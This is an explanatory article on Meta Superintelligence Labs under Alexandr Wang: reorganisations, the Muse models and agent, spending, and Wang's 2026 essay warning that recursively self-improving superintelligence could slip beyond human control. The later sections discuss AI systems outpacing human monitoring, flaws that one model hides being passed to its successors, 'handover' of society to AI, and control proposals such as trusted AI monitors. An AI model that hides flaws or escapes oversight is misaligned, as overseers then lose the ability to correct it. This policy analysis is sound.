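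Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what it paid its recruits. Sam Altman said it was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, a claim that Fortune (2025) and many others repeated. Altman was losing staff to Meta and had an interest in making its recruits seem motivated by money. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI, denied receiving such a bonus and called the story "fake news". Later reports described a few packages worth more than $100 million in total, but these were spread over several years and were not signing bonuses.

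In July Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that within days of joining Meta he had threatened to return to OpenAI, and that he had signed the paperwork to do so before Meta gave him the title. Meta said he had been the lab's scientific lead from the start. LeCun kept his post as chief scientist of FAIR, so MSL had two chief scientists who disagreed about how to build advanced AI.

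### Four groups and 600 job cuts

Wang reorganised the division within two months. His August memo, which Bloomberg obtained, split MSL into four groups, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, would build Meta's large language models. The letters stand for "to be determined".
- FAIR would continue long-term research.
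- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, would turn models into features for Meta's apps.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, would run the computing systems.

Wang dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit that had worked on Llama, and reassigned its staff, with no job losses at this stage. The reorganization was Meta's fourth overhaul of its AI work in six months. Mimansa Jaiswal, a Meta research scientist, joked on X, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed". *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* also reports that the new team stopped working towards a public release of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

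MSL then paused hiring for all but essential roles while it planned its 2026 budget, according to a memo seen by The Verge. Wang's staff would meet weekly to decide on exceptions.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL, leaving it with roughly 3,000 people. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (quoted in Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025)). Meta's leaders had concluded that the older AI groups were too bureaucratic. The cuts followed the advice Wang says he gave in April, but the established teams lost jobs under a plan that favoured the newcomers.

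TBD Lab stayed small. According to FT中文网's *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, a Financial Times article from June 2026, about 100 researchers worked in a part of Meta's headquarters that required a special badge to enter, and Wang and Zuckerberg both had offices there. The lab had trouble writing an entirely new codebase for training models, and some recruits soon left. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple, moved to OpenAI after seven months. Inside Meta, Wang argued for putting better models first, while some other executives were more anxious to release products.

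The amount of money at stake kept growing. Late in 2025, before they had seen the new models, Zuckerberg and Wang were discussing a commitment that Zuckerberg later loosely put at "$100 billion or $200 billion". Wang told Collison that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside several times at a gathering in Hawaii to warn him that the next model had to be good. Witman notes that Meta spent $72.2 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Meta later expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

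### LeCun's departure and the doubts about Wang

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. His main reason for leaving was scientific. LeCun considers large language models useful but thinks they cannot lead to superintelligence, because a system learns too little about the physical world from text. He wanted to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will change. A system with such a model could simulate several actions and pick the one with the best predicted result. MSL was relying on language models for its future, and LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its new recruits were thoroughly committed to them and that his position at Meta had become politically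 difficult.

In the same interview, LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He acknowledged that Wang was intelligent and learned quickly, but said Wang did not yet understand how good research teams work or what attracts and repels the people in them, according to Benzinga's *Former Meta Scientist Says Mark Zuckerberg's New AI Chief Is 'Young'*. He predicted that many more people would leave. Wang had briefly been LeCun's boss on paper, though LeCun said Wang did not tell him what to do.

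LeCun was not a neutral judge, because he was starting a company on the premise that Meta had taken the wrong path. But others had made the same objection before Wang's first day as chief AI officer. Wang had never trained a leading model, and he had often stressed that he was not a researcher. When Goldman and Garfinkle asked a Meta AI researcher whether the scientists there would accept Wang as their leader, the researcher said "Nope". A former member of FAIR said Wang would not be accepted easily. A former manager at Scale replied that Wang was "a very technically capable guy" and more than a salesman.

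Zuckerberg chose Wang for abilities other than research. In the June 30 memo he called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation", and he told Collison that he had needed someone who could recruit the best researchers and convince them to leave their laboratories. Through Scale, Wang had also spent years selling data and evaluations to nearly every leading laboratory, which gave him knowledge that few researchers had. A research career is not the only route to running a laboratory, since Altman, whose company led the field, was an investor and entrepreneur.

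This defence works only if Wang could attract good researchers and knew when to defer to them. His ability to attract them is hard to judge from the hiring, because Zuckerberg courted many of the recruits himself and offered them enormous sums. Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former vice-president of AI research at Meta, told the Financial Times, "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen." Other current and former employees described his leadership as frenetic and doubted that Meta could reach the frontier of AI under him. LeCun's objection was therefore reasonable, but it could not be settled in the first nine months because MSL had not yet released a model.

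### The "sidelining" reports

In early March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal memo announcing a new applied AI engineering organisation at Meta. Maher Saba, a vice-president in Reality Labs, Meta's headset division, would run it and report to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. One team would make interfaces and tools, and the other would handle tasks, data collection and evaluations. Each manager could have up to 50 employees. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* says the organisation would work with MSL on a "data engine" to help the models improve faster.

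Some outlets presented this as a demotion for Wang. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* linked the new organisation to a wider reshuffle in which Wang had lost direct control of engineering teams, data pipelines and two models in development, code-named Avocado and Mango. It also said researchers who had worked under him now reported to other executives.

On March 9, Meta denied rumors that Mark Zuckerberg had sidelined Wang. Its spokesperson Andy Stone called them "totally false" on X and said that a major Indian newspaper had published something similar by mistake and then corrected it (Gairola, 2026, *Meta Shuts Down Rumors Mark Zuckerberg Sidelined Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang*).

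The published details of the memo support Stone's denial, though a company would probably deny such a story even if it were true. They describe a new group alongside MSL and do not take TBD Lab or its models away from Wang. Business Insider also reported that the group would work closely with MSL, according to eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*. The story did have some basis, because Wang had built Scale's business on collecting data and evaluating models, and Meta had just given a large share of that work to an organisation that did not report to him.

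Later events make a demotion look unlikely. TBD Lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April with Wang still in charge, and in June the Financial Times described him as one of the most influential executives at Meta. By October, according to 虎嗅网, more than 200 researchers reported to him directly.

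## The Muse models and Wang's warning about superintelligence (April to December 2026)

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg created the division. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, ranked the model among the top five. Wired covered the release that day under the headline "Meta's New AI Model Gives Mark Zuckerberg a Seat at the Big Kid's Table", so accounts that date it to July are wrong.

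The ranking was the first real evidence on whether LeCun's doubts about Wang were justified. A year after Llama 4, Meta had a competitive model again. It is harder to say how much of that was Wang's doing, because Meta had also hired expensive researchers and given them enormous computing power. MSL was also not yet at the top. According to Witman, Muse Wonder, released in October, was the first MSL model that Meta called frontier-class.

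### Closed and open models

Meta at first kept Muse Spark's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private, unlike those of its Llama models. People used Muse Spark through Meta's own services, including the Meta AI assistant.

Meta returned to open-weight models on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, which it marketed as small enough for a personal computer. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, or weights. Engineers often compress each one to half a byte, which would reduce the model to about 15 gigabytes, a size a well-equipped home computer can hold. The Apache License lets people modify the model and sell products based on it.

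On October 15 Meta released an open-weight Muse Spark, a far larger model with 816 billion parameters. A small routing network selects a few blocks of parameters to process each piece of text, so only 42 billion parameters, about 5%, are active at a time. The model therefore needs much less computation than its full size suggests. The computer must still hold every block in memory, which takes about 408 gigabytes with the same compression, so the open Muse Spark is mainly useful to companies and universities with their own servers.

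Three days earlier, Meta had released a better model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Meta was opening its small and older models but keeping tight control of its best. VentureBeat, in an article Witman cites, reported that the new model came in two versions, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and that outside developers could use only the weaker one through Meta's API.

This policy makes commercial sense, since a rival can't copy or resell a model it can't download. It also has a safety advantage. A company can withdraw a closed model if it later proves dangerous, but it can't take back published weights, and users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

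### The Muse agent

Meta also gave the name Muse to a personal AI agent, an app that carries out tasks for its user, and launched it in the United States on September 8. In October, Wang and Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint how they used it. Wang's agent finds and buys obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan every week. Zuckerberg has cameras in his gym, and Muse coaches him in mixed martial arts during the one-minute breaks between rounds.

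In Zuckerberg's example, the model can't usefully process a whole video file in the time available, so it writes a program that extracts still images. It examines his position in those images and might tell him that he has too much weight on his back leg. Zuckerberg sees none of the code. He told Collison that he had complained to the agent about taking 30 seconds of his minute and kept telling it to optimise itself. He expects people to produce a lot of software this way without knowing it.

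He and Wang said they had trained the models from the start to be good personal agents, with an emphasis on images and video. Zuckerberg called Meta's large stock of both "very helpful".

The app quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. People downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Witman. That was a strong start, but the figure includes people who soon stopped using it. TechCrunch asked in the headline of its launch article whether consumers would trust the app. People have reason to hesitate, since an agent that shops for them needs access to their money.

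### The cost and the October profiles

Meta needed Muse to succeed because it was spending so heavily. In January 2026, the low end of its capital spending forecast for the year was $115 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that the company raised the low end in every quarterly report that followed, and that by October it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion. The midpoint of that range is 94% more than the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025. Most of the increase was for AI infrastructure, which by October was passing five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

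Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had told Wang in Hawaii that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang recalled this cheerfully on the podcast the day Muse Wonder came out. Witman notes that investors had reacted badly to each increase in the spending forecast.

That month's profiles of Wang focused mostly on his closeness to Zuckerberg. Some also described resentment among Meta's staff and talk that Wang might one day succeed Zuckerberg as chief executive. The resentment is unsurprising after a year in which established teams lost jobs while the newcomers kept hiring. The talk of succession is speculation. Zuckerberg was 42, and because he controlled most of the votes at Meta, nobody could replace him without his consent.

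### *Superintelligence is Arriving*

On Sunday, November 22, Wang posted an essay on X titled *Superintelligence is Arriving*, prompted by a competitor's mathematical result. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model, Claude.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a smooth estimate, so the hypothesis tightly limits how irregular the primes can be.

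Alpöge supplied the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Sola (2026) reports in *Superintelligence* that on November 21 the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library used several checking programs to confirm that the code proves the right statement. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the AI at first, but then "Claude began to leave me in awe" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

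Wang treated the proof as a sign of what would happen in other fields. He wrote that it had come about with the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand". Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He also pointed to earlier progress. Sola mentions the models' results in mathematics competitions from late 2024, and The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) lists two years of advances in coding, cyber capabilities and agents.

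Wang concluded from this that the constraint on AI was "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He seems to have used "plumbing" to mean the technical work of connecting a model to the tools and data it needs.

Sola objects that intellectual work can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. A computer can check a formal proof, but a health policy has to work on real patients, through real institutions, among people who disagree about its aims. The objection is a good one, and Wang's own comparison to the Manhattan Project supports it. The project needed brilliant physicists, but most of its money went into factories that produced uranium and plutonium. Even if designing the bomb were a homework problem, the construction and experiments could still take years.

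### Why Wang doubts that people could keep control

Wang wrote that the models were clearly going to be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he also expected AI to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, and to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics until people could not keep up.

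AI research resembles mathematics more than health policy does, because much of it produces a score. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, trains a model and measures whether the model improved. Recursive self-improvement could begin once an AI system can do all of these steps without waiting for a person.

How fast it could go depends on the slowest step. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to produce a new model, with 9 spent on thinking and coding and 3 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 3.9 months. Even if AI does them instantly, the cycle still takes 3 months, so progress is at most four times as fast. Going further would take more chips, or research methods that need fewer experiments. Sola similarly lists energy, chips, data and money among the limits on an endless loop of improvement.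 Wang himself had named experimentation as an obstacle.

Such limits reduce the danger but don't remove it. In the example, a team used to testing one new model a year would have to test four, each designed by a system that might understand the work better than they did. The team would be under pressure to let AI do the testing too. A flaw that one model hid or missed could then pass to its successors. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* that Wang expected research to move too fast for people to understand or monitor.

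Wang found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He was expressing doubt, and the published extracts contain no proof that control is impossible. Limits on self-improvement would address the first danger but not the second, because a system a thousand times more capable than people might be just as hard to control even if human researchers had built it slowly. Taken literally, Wang's second doubt is a reason not to build such a system at all.

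He did not draw that conclusion in the passages the press quoted. He accused the AI industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Laboratories, he argued, would have to act in "meaningfully" different ways from their default path and build technology that gave all people more agency.

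The passages that Lichtenberg, Giella and The Express Tribune quote from the essay do not call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, although some online accounts of the essay say Meta supports an immediate one. Wang objected to self-improvement without constraints, and the policy he defended later that day would allow some of it. It is also unclear whether the essay was a company statement. Wang posted it on his own account, but Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) attributes the warning to Meta in its headline.

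### The reactions and Wang's reply

The essay had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to The Next Web. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness". He wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the leading laboratories from handing control of humanity to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, noted that the warning came from the head of Meta's own superintelligence lab and asked how many more it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction".

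Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked much the same question. According to Giella, she wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She already supported the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, and in September she had joined 40 other representatives in urging President Trump to lead international efforts on AI safety. Her proposals went well beyond what Wang had asked for, though his warning was useful to her.

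Many of these reactions reflected the charge that Wang was building the thing he was warning about. He led Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta was about to spend around $140 billion in a year, largely on AI.

Wang answered Favreau the same day. He wrote that his warning was not unique and added, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable". He said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done, that Meta was investing more in safety every day, and that it had "rigorous processes" to make sure each step was safe. He also cited Meta's decision to delay the launch of a Muse model by months, and noted that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta's own, to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

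The delay is the most persuasive of these points because it cost Meta money. Its very expensive data centres earned less than they could have during each month without a new model. But Lichtenberg, who reports the remark, does not say which model was delayed or what the testers found. Companies also hold back models that perform poorly, as Meta had done with Behemoth in 2025, so a delay alone doesn't show that safety came first. Outsiders can learn even less from the mention of rigorous processes without the test results.

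Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power is more concrete, but it includes no number. Most people would call 90% a vast majority, yet if a laboratory spending as much as Meta used 90% of its computing power for customers, the remaining tenth would correspond to about $14 billion a year, roughly what Meta paid for its share of Scale AI. The two uses are also hard to separate. A model that writes code for Meta's engineers is doing ordinary work, but some of that code will help to train its successor. Outsiders would need access to a laboratory's records to tell whether it was following the proposal.

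### Zuckerberg's essay and the argument over "handover"

In an essay in August, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence would be among the most important technologies in history, but that he found it "surprising" how much AI developers talked of doom. He did not understand why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He also distrusted the idea that AI was so dangerous that only a few should control it. He proposed preserving a balance of power by "delivering superintelligence to everyone".

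Wang's essay partly fits this. Both men want AI to give people more agency and reject the idea that the industry has only one possible future. But three months after Zuckerberg complained about doom, his chief AI officer wrote that humanity might lose control. Zuckerberg's remedy of giving everyone access to superintelligence does not address that fear. It could stop one government or company from dominating the rest, provided that people can control the systems they receive. If they can't, wider access gives more people systems they can't control. As Sola points out, whoever owns the servers and the data also keeps much of the power. For Muse, that is Meta, at least for the models it does not publish.

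*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, had relied on rival states to deter one another from reckless projects. In November he put more emphasis on choices that the companies themselves could make, and told Favreau's readers that "Leaders and leadership matter more than ever."

"Handover" was already a contested word by then. Critics used "handoverism" for the belief that humans should eventually let AI systems take charge, which they attributed to many people at AI companies. On November 25 Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising such views held inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding them. Rejecting a handover therefore carried little risk for an executive at another laboratory, particularly in the week when Anthropic's model had produced the most famous result in mathematics.

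In *Being Against Handoverism*, a commentary published on December 4, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the companies had no real alternative to a handover. He wrote that most AI leaders know people don't want one but offer only vague, appealing phrases in its place. The only plan he knew of that avoided both a handover and anything at least as bad was not to build superintelligent AI.

Others had proposed more specific measures. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, wanted companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they had automated. Boaz Barak of OpenAI suggested using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep them below a dangerous level of ability. Mowshowitz thought Barak's plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak did not know a good way to set or enforce one. Wang's call for "meaningfully" different action has the same problem, because a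 company that slows down alone may fall behind.
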